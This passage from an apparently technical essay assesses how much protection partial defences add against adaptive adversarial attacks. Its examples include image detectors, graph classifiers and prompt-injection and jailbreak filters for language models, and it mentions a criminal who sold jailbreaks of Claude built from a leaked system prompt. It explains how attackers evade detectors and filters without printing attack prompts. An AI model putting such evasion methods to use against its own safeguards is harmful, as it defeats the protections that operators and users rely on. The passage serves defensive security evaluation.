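Knowledge also spreads from skilled attackers to unskilled ones. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on six ways to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude. By 21 June, he was advertising a tool that scans websites for weaknesses, with the jailbreaks built in. His advertisement is the only evidence of how well the tool worked, but a buyer would not have needed to understand the safeguards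 or even know about them.

This seems to conflict with the forum members' complaint that jailbreaks stop working within days. Both can be true if a few people keep finding new methods and sell them to many others who cannot find their own. In that case, the share of attackers who adapt is a poor guide to the danger, because one adaptive toolmaker may be behind thousands of attacks. A defender therefore needs to know what share of the *harm* comes from informed attacks.

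That share can also change in response to the defence. Attackers have little reason to study a detector that few systems use. If the detector became standard, they might find the effort worthwhile, and their present behaviour would be a poor guide to what they would do then.

### Keeping the design secret

Cryptographers have long advised against relying on a secret design to keep attackers uninformed. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon restated Kerckhoffs's principle as the assumption that the enemy knows the system, a rule now called Shannon's maxim.

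The legal scholar Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, set this tradition against a military one. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, whereas a slogan of the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire argued that each is right under different conditions, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

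| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In the open-source case, disclosure lets outside experts find and fix mistakes, and attackers learn little that they could not have found out anyway. In the military case, the enemy learns where the defences are, and the defenders have less need for disclosure because they can already pass on improvements through the chain of command.

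According to Swire, secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden pit stops the first intruder, but later ones will walk around it. Most computer defences face repeated attacks that take little effort, and the attacker can learn something from each one. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains that Swire's model has a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns each time. L is low for secret surveillance because the person being watched gets no sign of it, so secrecy helps a great deal.

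A detector's L depends on what the attacker can see. If it rejects an image at once, the attacker learns something more about its rules. Facebook's spam system, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, reveals less because it combines the results of several layers and does not act immediately, so a spammer cannot easily tell which part of a message triggered it.

For language models, disclosure helps attackers. Trim said his tool's prompt came from another Claude model's leaked system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape a model's behaviour. The security researchers who reported on him explained that someone who knows the exact wording can work around each clause instead of guessing. Nasr and colleagues measured this effect on MELON, a defence that relies partly on a hidden test prompt. Their automated attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and 76% of the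 time without knowing about it, so secrecy stopped some attacks but not most.

Swire's position is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle as a rule for testing. A developer can measure a defence assuming that attackers know everything, and still not publish the details. Any protection from secrecy then adds to the measured result. That extra protection is unlikely to last if attackers can send unlimited queries, and a leak may be impossible to repair. A defender who loses a key can generate another, but the developers of the rule-based detector could not replace "every cat is an animal" with a different rule that is equally true.

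### Layers that fail together

Security engineers rarely rely on a single defence. In Facebook's system, the first layers stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. A spammer has to get past every layer, and all of them mix machine learning with other methods. Shi and colleagues argue for defences at every level, including the model's training, the application around it and the hardware it runs on. A detector that stops only some attacks could still be worth having if the other layers miss those attacks.

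Whether they are cannot be worked out from each layer's own score. Suppose that two filters each miss 10 of the same 100 attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. The result depends on how far their misses overlap:

| Of the 10 attacks that filter A misses, filter B also misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| All 10 | 10% |

People often multiply the two rates, 10% × 10%, and announce that only 1% of attacks will get through. That is correct only if the filters fail independently, meaning that filter B misses 10% of the attacks that filter A misses, just as it misses 10% of attacks in general. If ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses, the share that gets past both is

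0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

A correlation of only 0.1 between the filters' misses nearly doubles the share of attacks that get past both, from 1% to 1.9%. At a correlation of 1, the filters miss the same attacks and the second adds nothing. The share falls to zero only at a correlation of −1/9, where each filter catches everything the other misses.

Similar detectors are likely to fail on the same attacks. Of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked, three were small language models of the same type, trained on similar mixtures of harmless text and known attacks. The successful attacks often read like ordinary office messages, which any detector of this kind would find hard to flag without also blocking legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding more detectors does not solve the problem, and their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

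The overlap matters more against an adaptive attacker, who can look for attacks beyond the fixed set of 100 in the table. Carlini and Wagner merged a classifier and its detector into one function, which let a single search defeat both. The same approach can include a second detector. If any inputs fool both filters, the attacker will look for those, however rare they were in the original test.

Combining defences can even reduce robustness. Tramèr and colleagues examined several defences whose inventors had combined them with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either part. Many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The inventors had trained them on attacks too weak to find adversarial examples reliably, so the models had not learned to resist stronger ones. The rule-based defence is an encouraging exception, since rule training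 and rejection gained more together than separately.

Every extra filter rejects some legitimate inputs. If two filters each reject 5% of them, the pair rejects between 5% and 10%. A second filter that misses the same attacks as the first adds no protection and may still reject more legitimate inputs. To find out whether a second filter helps, a developer has to run both filters on the same attacks, count the attacks that pass both, and then test the pair against an adaptive attacker.

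### Time to notice and respond

A detector that blocks an attempt also leaves a record of it. If one account sends fifty images in an hour and the detector rejects forty of them, the operator can suspend the account, look at the images and change the defence before the attacker finds an image that works. Hughes and colleagues think such delays have already affected cybercrime, because safeguards make methods harder to use for long enough to stop criminals from building large operations around any one of them. They add that the police can use a chatbot to watch what its users do.

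A successful evasion gives the operator no visible sign that it happened. In a reply to Swire's draft, Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected to comparing computer security with physical security. He asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?", whereas the owner of a stolen chair would miss it. When the rule-based detector accepts an altered image, the operator sees an ordinary image with consistent labels.

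The extra time therefore helps only if the attacker fails first, where the defender can see it. An attacker who trains a surrogate model can make all the mistakes in private and arrive with an attack that works. Attackers can do the same with open models and open-source filters. Trim, by contrast, published a tutorial twelve weeks before his product, and anyone reading the forum could have used that time to fix the weaknesses he described.

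Partial protection may also lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Nasr and colleagues warn that success on fixed tests gives a "false sense of security", and that defences with near-perfect scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. They are describing test results and did not study how operators behave. But a company that would never have let an unprotected assistant read its customers' email might do so after installing a filter. If the filter halves the success rate of attacks but the company connects twice as many mailboxes, the customers as a group are no safer.

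This objection applies more to how people describe a defence than to whether they should use it. An operator who has read only that a filter stops 95% of attacks is likely to trust it too much. Also reporting that it stops only 30% of adaptive attacks gives the operator a reason to keep the mailboxes disconnected.

### When the reasons hold

The value of partial protection depends first on how much harm one success does. Each spam message does a little harm, so a filter that stops a third of them prevents roughly a third of the harm. A single stolen password, however, may do all its damage at once. If a detector stops 30% of an adaptive attacker's attempts, and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Partial protection is then of little use unless the defender limits the number of attempts or reacts to the first failed attempt.

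The four reasons have further conditions of their own:

| Reason | Holds when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion is costly | Each new target needs fresh work, or the defender can quickly disable a shared attack | One attack works on everyone for months, or a cheap substitute is available |
| Many attackers do not adapt | Uninformed attackers cause much of the harm, and knowledge spreads slowly | A few skilled people supply tools to the rest |
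| Layers add up | The layers miss different attacks, even when one attacker targets them all | The layers share a design or training data |
| It buys time | Failed attempts are visible and someone acts on them | Attackers can practise in private, or the first success does lasting harm |

The rule-based detector meets some of these conditions. An attacker has to run a new search for every image, which limits reuse, and an operator can monitor the detector's rejections. But an attacker with a good surrogate could avoid being noticed, and the developers could not change the rules after a leak. Its usefulness as an extra layer is also uncertain, because Melacci and colleagues compared it with Neural Rejection as an alternative and did not report how many attacks would have got past both.

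## Measuring what remains against an undefended baseline

All four reasons for keeping a partial defence depend on how much protection it adds. A robust accuracy of 60% does not measure this by itself, because the same classifier might have scored 55% or 10% without the defence. The residual benefit is the gap between the defended and undefended scores when both versions face the best attacks the testers can build.

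### The formula

To measure the residual benefit, a tester attacks the defended system in every way that seems promising, including at least one attack designed to beat the defence. The tester then removes the defence and attacks what is left with whatever works best on that. For a system S tested on n inputs, robust accuracy is

R(S) = (1/n) × Σᵢ minₐ c(S, a, xᵢ)

where c is 1 if S handles input xᵢ correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. The minimum runs over all the attacks tried on S, so an input counts as correct only if S withstood every one of them. Then

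residual benefit = R(defended) − R(undefended)

Averaging over images before taking the minimum over attacks can overstate a classifier's accuracy. Suppose that one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 4 of a set of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 8. The classifier scores 60% against the first attack and 50% against the second, so a tester who reports the worst attack will report 50%. But an attacker who can use both will fool it on images 1 to 8, so the true figure is 20%. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the best attack for each image. Carlini and colleagues repeat the advice and add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image result.

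Many tests still report one figure per attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) instead gives the highest success rate any attack reached against each defence. It does so on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, since running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. A defence's benefit on such cases will probably be larger than its benefit across all cases.

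An attack designed for a defence is not always the strongest one against it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the language model, in three applications. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on average and the adaptive attack 2.6%, so the defence's benefit should be calculated from the 4.2%. Even that may be too low, because the stronger attack may differ by application. The standard attack succeeded more often in the Slack application (10.8% against 4.2%), but if the average weights the three applications equally, the adaptive attack must have succeeded more often across the other two.

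### The rule-based detector

Melacci and colleagues ran five attacks on their ANIMALS photographs, with full access to the classifier. The table shows the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy in per cent. FAB-T looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and Square uses only the classifier's scores.

| Attack | Undefended | Rule training only | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-aware | 25.6 | 31.7 | 60.7 |
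| APGD-CE | 21.9 | 51.1 | 66.6 |
| APGD-T | 12.9 | 18.0 | 97.3 |
| FAB-T | 20.0 | 29.5 | 99.8 |
| Square | 96.3 | 97.7 | 99.9 |

The benefit measured under a single attack depends heavily on the attack chosen. The defence adds 3.6 points under Square and 84.4 under APGD-T. Under the rule-aware attack it adds 60.7 − 25.6 = 35.1 points, which is the first estimate given earlier.

The formula requires the lowest figure in each column, which gives 60.7 − 12.9 = 47.8 points. The whole increase comes from the lower baseline. The rule-aware attack is partly designed to keep the labels consistent, which is no help against a classifier that never checks them. Melacci and colleagues also note that the APGD attacks use a better search method, with several restarts and a step size that adjusts automatically. The undefended classifier was therefore weaker than the 25.6% figure suggested, and the defence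 added more than that figure implied.

The benefit of a defence is the defended system's score minus the undefended baseline's, so too weak an attack on the baseline understates the benefit, and too weak an attack on the defended system overstates it. Both errors occurred with the lighter version of the classifier. The rule-aware attack left the defended system at 56.8% and the undefended one at 25.0%, a benefit of 31.8 points. APGD-CE, which ignores the rules, lowered the defended score to 47.8%, and APGD-T lowered the undefended score to 14.9%. The benefit is then 32.9 points, almost the same, because both earlier scores had been about ten points too high.

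The published figures are averages for each attack, so neither 35.1 nor 47.8 is a worst case for the fine-tuned classifier. If the five attacks all fooled the full defence on different images, they would together succeed on 75.7% of images, leaving a robust accuracy of 24.3%. If the rule-aware attack succeeded on every image that any other attack did, robust accuracy would stay at 60.7%. By the same reasoning, the undefended classifier could score anything from 0% to 12.9%. The residual benefit against these five attacks is therefore between 11.4 and 60.7 points. It is probably much nearer to 47.8 than to 11.4, since attacks tend to succeed on the same easy images, but finding the exact figure would require the per-image records. An attack that combined APGD's search with knowledge of the rules might lower the figure further, but Melacci and colleagues did not try one.

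The table also shows how much each half of the defence contributes. Under the strongest listed attack on each system, rule training raises accuracy from 12.9% to 18.0%, and adding the detector raises it to 60.7%. A developer who has already trained a classifier on the rules should expect a gain of 42.7 percentage points from the detector, and one who has only an ordinary classifier should expect 47.8 from the full defence.

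### When rejections count as successes

On CIFAR-100, the full defence scored 56.7% on clean images and 67.0% under the Square attack. The score was higher under attack because Melacci and colleagues count a rejection as an error on a clean image but as a success on an attacked one.

The system can accept an image and label it correctly, accept it and label it wrongly, or reject it. The score on clean images counts only the first outcome, but the score under attack also counts rejections. An attack that changed nothing would therefore raise the score by the false rejection rate. The researchers had set the detector to reject 10% of ordinary validation images, and the two CIFAR-100 scores differ by 10.3 points. Without the detector, the same classifier scored 60.0% on clean images and 60.1% under Square, so the attack had no effect and nearly all the difference comes from the scoring.

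Counting rejections as successes for the defence makes sense if the attacker needs a wrong label to be accepted, as a spammer does, but less sense if the attacker only wants the system to stop working. For example, a driver-assistance system that rejects every altered stop sign still fails to recognise them. If a test report gives the shares of inputs classified correctly, classified wrongly and rejected, for both clean and attacked inputs, readers can apply whichever rule suits their case.

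A simple control shows how much of a detector's score comes from rejecting things at all. Take the undefended classifier and reject a random share r of its inputs without looking at them. Under the same scoring, its robust accuracy R becomes

r + (1 − r) × R

With r = 10%, the undefended ANIMALS classifier's score rises from 25.6% to 33.0% under the rule-aware attack, a gain of 7.4 points even though the control detects nothing. The next table shows the control's results on both datasets under the same attack.

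| System | ANIMALS | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 25.6 | 29.0 |
| Undefended, 10% rejected at random | 33.0 | 36.1 |
| Undefended, with the detector | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| Rule training only | 31.7 | 31.4 |
| Rule training, 10% rejected at random | 38.5 | 38.3 |
| Rule training, with the detector | 60.7 | 37.6 |

On ANIMALS, the full defence beats random rejection by more than 22 points. On CIFAR-100, random rejection does better than the detector, with or without rule training. This is possible because an informed attacker can alter an image to evade the rules but cannot influence a random draw. If each system faces its strongest listed attack instead, the full defence on CIFAR-100 beats random rejection only slightly, by 37.6% to 35.5%.

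Random rejection would cut the rule-trained CIFAR-100 classifier's clean accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0%. The detector cuts it only to 56.7%, because many of the clean images it rejects are ones the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Rejecting 5.5% of images at random would bring clean accuracy to the same 56.7% and robust accuracy under the rule-aware attack to 35.2%, which is 2.4 points below the detector's. Only a small part of the 8.6 points that the full defence appeared to add on CIFAR-100 therefore reflects any ability to tell attacked images from ordinary ones.

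The same adjustment can be used to compare two detectors that reject different shares of legitimate inputs. On ANIMALS, the detector without rule training scored 39.3% under the rule-aware attack and Neural Rejection scored 37.3%, but Neural Rejection had the higher clean accuracy, 98.6% against 92.7%. If Neural Rejection also discarded 6% of its inputs at random, its clean accuracy would fall to 92.7% and its score under attack would rise to 41.1%, above the other detector's 39.3%. The full defence still leads Neural Rejection after the same correction, by 60.7% to 40.7%.

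If researchers can adjust a detector's threshold, they can avoid these corrections by measuring all detectors at the same false rejection rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the share of attacks caught when the detector rejects 1% of legitimate inputs, and preferably a curve covering every threshold. They note that a detector with "60% accuracy" may be very useful or worthless, depending on which kind of mistake it makes. On handwritten digits, one detector in their study caught 62% of attacks made without knowledge of it. But it also rejected 37% of ordinary images, and rejecting images at random at that rate would have caught 37% of the attacks.

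Language-model filters need a similar check, since a model that refuses everything is never jailbroken. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared three defences and an undefended baseline on two models, with an attacker who had ten attempts at each harmful request. It also reports the defences' effect on harmless requests. The defence that checked both the prompt and the response had the lowest attack success rate on both models, and its advantage did not come from refusing more often.

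Raw counts of successful attacks can make defences look harmful when more defended systems than undefended ones were tested. In the same study, the adaptive attacker succeeded 664 times against defended models and 366 times against undefended ones. However, the study tested three defences on two models, which makes six defended systems and two undefended ones. If the attacker tried equally often on each system, it succeeded about 111 times per defended system and 183 times per undefended one.

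### How common attacks must be

The full defence gains 35.1 points on attacked ANIMALS images under the rule-aware attack and loses 5.4 points on clean ones. Whether it reduces the total number of errors depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. Call that share p, the gain g and the loss l. The two effects balance when p × g = (1 − p) × l, so the break-even share is

p* = l / (l + g)

For the rule-based detector, the break-even share is 5.4 / (5.4 + 35.1) = 13.3%. If a smaller share of images are attacks, the defence causes more errors than it prevents. The larger gain of 47.8 points lowers the break-even share to 10.2%, but few systems receive even that proportion of attacks.

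This assumes that all errors cost the same, which is rarely true. A false rejection may cost a few seconds of someone's time, while a successful attack may let a criminal into a building. If an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an error on a clean one, the formula becomes

p* = l / (l + k × g)

| Cost of an attack error relative to a clean error | Break-even, gain of 35.1 points | Break-even, gain of 47.8 points |
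|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Equal | 13.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 times | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 100 times | 0.15% | 0.11% |

How much worse a successful attack is than a false rejection matters far more than which of the two gains is used. A developer can often decide without knowing whether the defence adds 35 or 48 points, but may be unable to decide without knowing whether a successful attack is ten or a hundred times as bad as a false rejection. At the other end of the table, Carlini and colleagues note that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks are very rare and the errors they cause do little harm.

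Real attackers are a mixture, and the gain should be an average over them. If a share q of attacks comes from informed attackers and the rest from unaware ones, then

g = q × g(informed) + (1 − q) × g(unaware)

Under Melacci and colleagues' own attack, the full defence gains 35.1 points against an attacker who has the model and the rules, and 47.1 points against one who has neither. If the attacks are split evenly between these two attackers, the gain is 41.1 points and the break-even share at equal costs is 11.6%.

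With the strongest listed attack in each setting, the order reverses. The gain is 47.8 points against informed attackers but only 82.2 − 47.2 = 35.0 against unaware ones, who often fail even without a defence. An equal mix of the two then breaks even at 11.5%, and the make-up of the attackers hardly matters for this detector.

It matters more for a detector like the one imagined earlier, which stops 95% of unaware attacks and 30% of adaptive ones. If the detector rejects 5% of legitimate inputs and every attack on the undefended system succeeds, the break-even share is 5.0% when all attackers are unaware and 14.3% when all are informed.

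A defence cannot reduce attack success where attacks already fail without it. In the tests of Progent, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 58% of the time in the Slack application, 19% in a banking application and never in an office workspace application. The defence had no successful attacks to prevent in the workspace, yet the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 56.3% to 28.5%. That share fell by a similar amount in Slack, from 47.5% to 20.8%, but there the defence cut attack success from 58% to 10.8%. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many calls to the language model. An average over the three applications would hide that the defence is worth considering in Slack but useless in the workspace.

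### Ten detectors and the choice of baseline

In their study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner measured the benefit in a different unit, distortion. They let the attack change each image as much as it needed to and recorded the average distance between the original and altered images. Such an attack should always succeed eventually, so its success rate carries little information. The residual benefit is the extra distortion that the detector forces on an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

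The next table shows five of the results. The digits come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Distances are Euclidean, as in the work of Melacci and colleagues.

| Detector | Images | Undefended | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" category to the classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
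| Second network that reads the image | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Compares the image's inner representation with the training data | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |

The percentages are hard to interpret without the distances themselves. After a 34% increase in distortion, the altered photographs still looked identical to the originals. At a distance of 3.81, people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit. The last detector, which uses a technique called dropout, also raised the distortion on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, but those images too remained indistinguishable from the originals. Carlini and Wagner regarded this detector as the only one of the ten that they had not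 completely broken.

Results on digits also predicted little about results on photographs. The detector with the largest increase in the table did not work at all on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80% of the altered images as more typical of their new class than the originals were of theirs. Five of the ten detectors added nothing, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

These comparisons are fair because Carlini and Wagner attacked both systems under the same conditions. When the attacker had only a surrogate model, the average distortion was 5.3 against the first detector in the table and 5.1 against the undefended classifier, so the detector added 4%. Comparing 5.3 with the 2.05 that an attacker with full access needed on the undefended classifier would overstate the detector's benefit, because most of that difference comes from the attacker's lack of access.

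A baseline can be the wrong one to compare against even when it has been attacked correctly. Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a defence that compresses each image to a few numbers before classifying it, so that an attacker has fewer directions in which to change it. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions, which kept between 9 and 784 numbers per image of a digit. The version that kept 25 was nearly three times as hard to fool as the one that kept all 784. Measured against the usual baseline, the same classifier without the defence, this is one of the largest benefits in the study.

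However, compression destroys the arrangement of the pixels, so the defence has to use a simpler network than the convolutional type that is standard for images. Almost any ordinary convolutional network, undefended, was harder to fool than the best compressed version. It was also more accurate, at 99.5% against about 97%. Carlini and Wagner then tested a variant that compresses the image and expands it again, so they could use a convolutional network both with and without the defence. Compression made no difference in that test. The defence had improved a weak classifier, but anyone who adopted it would have given up a better one.

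The baseline should be whatever the developer would use if the defence did not exist, which is often another defence. Athalye and colleagues examined *thermometer encoding*, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, like a thermometer filled up to a mark. Its inventors had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A better attack reduced this to 30%. That is about 30 points above an ordinary classifier, which scores about 0% at the same budget, but 17 points below adversarial training alone, which scores 47%.

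Athalye and colleagues found a similar result for PixelDefend, which tries to change an image so that it more closely resembles those the classifier was trained on. It raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack to 9% and added nothing to an adversarially trained one. Both defences still help someone who would otherwise have no protection, but not someone who can use adversarial training.

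### Defences that make a system easier to attack

Residual benefit can be negative even when measured against the same system without the defence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) reports several cases among classifiers for networks, such as papers that cite one another. These classifiers label each item partly by its neighbours, and an attacker can mislead them by adding or removing links. The perturbation budget is the share of links that the attacker may change.

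The researchers sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven well-known ones before running any experiments. They tuned both the defences and the undefended network to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. An untuned baseline would have made the defences look better. For each budget, they kept the strongest attack on each system and plotted the defence's accuracy minus the undefended network's accuracy.

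Almost half of the defences fell below zero on that plot, and most of the others stayed close to it. One defence, which simplifies the network of links before using it, dropped below 24% accuracy on one dataset when the attacker changed 2% of the links. Two defences kept some benefit in some settings, but the benefit was smaller than originally reported and depended on the dataset.

In half of these tests, the attacker makes one set of changes that has to mislead the classifier about all the items at once. The per-input minimum in the formula could combine results from different altered networks, which no attacker could do. Here, Mujkanovic and colleagues were right to take the strongest attack at each budget.

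They also used a second baseline, a classifier that ignores the links altogether. It is less accurate on clean data, but an attacker who changes links cannot affect it. If c(b) is a system's accuracy when the attacker has budget b, and m is the accuracy of the classifier without links, the researchers score the system by the area

∫ (c(b) − m) db, from b = 0 to the budget b₀ at which c(b₀) = m

Beyond b₀, the best response to the attack is to discard the links, so how well the defence uses them no longer matters.

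In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found that defending an image classifier can make it less robust. They studied nine defences that either clean up each image when it arrives or adjust the classifier to it. The table shows six of them on CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column compares the time to classify an image with the time the classifier needs alone.

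| What the defence does | Reported by its inventors | Croce and colleagues | Same classifier without it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer designed to return to a stable state | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Shifts the image to raise the loss for every class | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Removes what a second network recognises as an attack | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Restores patterns that natural images share | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
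| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The first four defences made the classifier easier to attack, though some of the losses are small enough to be chance. Several of these tests used 1,000 images, and at that sample size an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing both systems on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but a loss of one or two points is still better read as "no benefit" than as proof of harm. The 5.5-point loss in the third row is harder to attribute to chance.

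Such a defence can do harm by changing answers that were right. The second defence in the table shifts the image, which can cause a misclassification that the attack alone had failed to cause. The fifth defence cannot change any answer, right or wrong, because it only makes the classifier more confident in the answer it has already chosen. Its apparent gain of more than 12 points therefore came entirely from attacks that the false confidence had caused to fail.

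The last defence has the largest residual benefit of the nine, at 33.7 points, but only because its classifier started with no protection. The classifier in the second row scores 63.0% without the added defence. The three defences left out of the table added between 3.7 and 5.6 points to baselines below 8%.

Croce and colleagues found that whether the third defence showed a positive or negative benefit depended on the attack. The classifier alone scored 49.3%. When they tested the defended version on adversarial images made for the undefended classifier, it scored 56.0%, an apparent benefit of 6.7 points. When they attacked the defended version directly, it scored 43.8%, a benefit of −5.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the apparent benefit was 9.0 points and the real benefit was −5.1 points.

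On a third dataset, photographs of house numbers, the defence still helped under direct attack, raising accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. But Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can produce a classifier with more than 40% robust accuracy on the same images. The 18.6-point gain therefore benefits only someone who would otherwise have deployed the weaker classifier.

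## Checking that the benefit is not the product of a weak attack

An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness. If it fools a defended classifier on 40% of images, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and it may be much lower, because a better attack might succeed on the rest. Any benefit that the defence still appears to have may therefore be due to a weak attack.

One example shows how far the limit can move. The inventors of a 2019 defence combined several image classifiers, trained to differ from one another, and reported a robust accuracy of 48% when each pixel could change by 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same trained models and began by changing only the settings of the inventors' attack:

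| Cumulative change to the attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts per image | 7 |
| A different kind of attack on the images that remained | 5 |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0 |

A tester who stopped at the third row would have reported a partly effective defence.

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can reject a flawed proof without showing that the theorem is false, and a reader who finds a flaw in an evaluation likewise has reason to doubt the result, even if nobody has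 broken the defence yet.

The residual benefit is the difference between two accuracies measured under attack. Each is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it, and the defended system's accuracy usually has further to fall. The strongest attack on the undefended ANIMALS classifier left it with 12.9% accuracy, so a better attack could lower that by at most 12.9 points, compared with up to 60.7 points for the full defence.

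### The dropout detector

Carlini and Wagner nearly overestimated the dropout detector in this way in 2017. It classifies each image many times (30 in their tests), with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. Its inventors hoped that the predictions would vary more for altered images than for ordinary ones.

The detector caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered photographs when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then adapted their attack by merging the classifier and the detector into one function, as they had for other detectors. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks.

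They could have reported 60% detection against an attacker with full knowledge and full access. Instead, they looked for the reason. Their search minimises

(size of the change)² + c × loss

where the constant c sets how much a wrong label matters compared with a small change. This works only if the loss stays on roughly the same scale throughout the search. The dropout detector calculates its variation from the classifier's probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c worked and the search rarely got anywhere.

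Their second attack did not use the detector's score. They made several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and looked for an image to which every copy gave the same wrong label. If enough copies agree, the detector's random runs will almost certainly agree too, so it will find little variation to flag. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, with only the objective changed and the detector and the attacker's knowledge the same as before.

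The detector still forced larger changes to the images, and here there is good reason to believe the benefit was real. An attacker cannot know which parts of the network will be switched off, so the altered image has to fool many versions at once. An attacker using a surrogate model faces much the same task. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector through a surrogate on handwritten digits, they needed only 15% more distortion than with full access to reach the same 98% success rate.

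### Obfuscated gradients

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues gave a name to a common cause of such failures. A defence has *obfuscated gradients* if its design leaves the attacker without a gradient that leads towards adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual search cannot find them. Athalye and colleagues distinguished three forms and found a way round each:

| Problem | Cause | Solution |
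|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding, or numerical errors | Run the defence normally, but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Many repeated computations, which make the gradient extremely small or large | Rewrite the search in terms of other variables, so that it avoids the repeated computations |

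"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. When these were tested without the adversarial training that some of them included, the paper's attacks reduced four to 0% accuracy, one to 5% and one to 9%.

The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%, but nobody should rely on that remainder. Athalye and colleagues found that the principle behind the defence provided no robustness, and that the attack fell short only because the defence worked imperfectly in practice.

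The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One kept 47%, and the other kept 15% at about half the budget.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences in 2020, showing that having some kind of adaptive test is not enough. Eight had a robust accuracy below 5% on colour photographs. Two others had to be measured by how much an attack must change the input. One was meant to stop attacks that alter only a few pixels, but the typical attack had to change 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 without the defence. The other, for a speech recogniser, raised the distortion needed from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536.

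The remaining three kept some robust accuracy, shown here in per cent:

| Defence | Inventors' attack | New attack | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes the image with other images before classifying it | about 57 | 43.9 | 42.5 for the same classifier without the mixing |
| Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35 | 15 | At least 10 for its classifier without the reconstruction |
| The same, with adversarial training | 50 | 32 | Over 40 for adversarial training alone |
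| Ordinary classifier with a separate detector for each class | 30 | 11 | |
| The detectors alone, used as a classifier | 55 | 37 | Higher for adversarial training alone |

Little of this remainder is residual benefit. The mixing adds only 1.4 points. The pixel-deleting defence weakens adversarial training. Without adversarial training, most of the remaining 15% seems to come from training the classifier on damaged images, since that classifier resists some attacks by itself.

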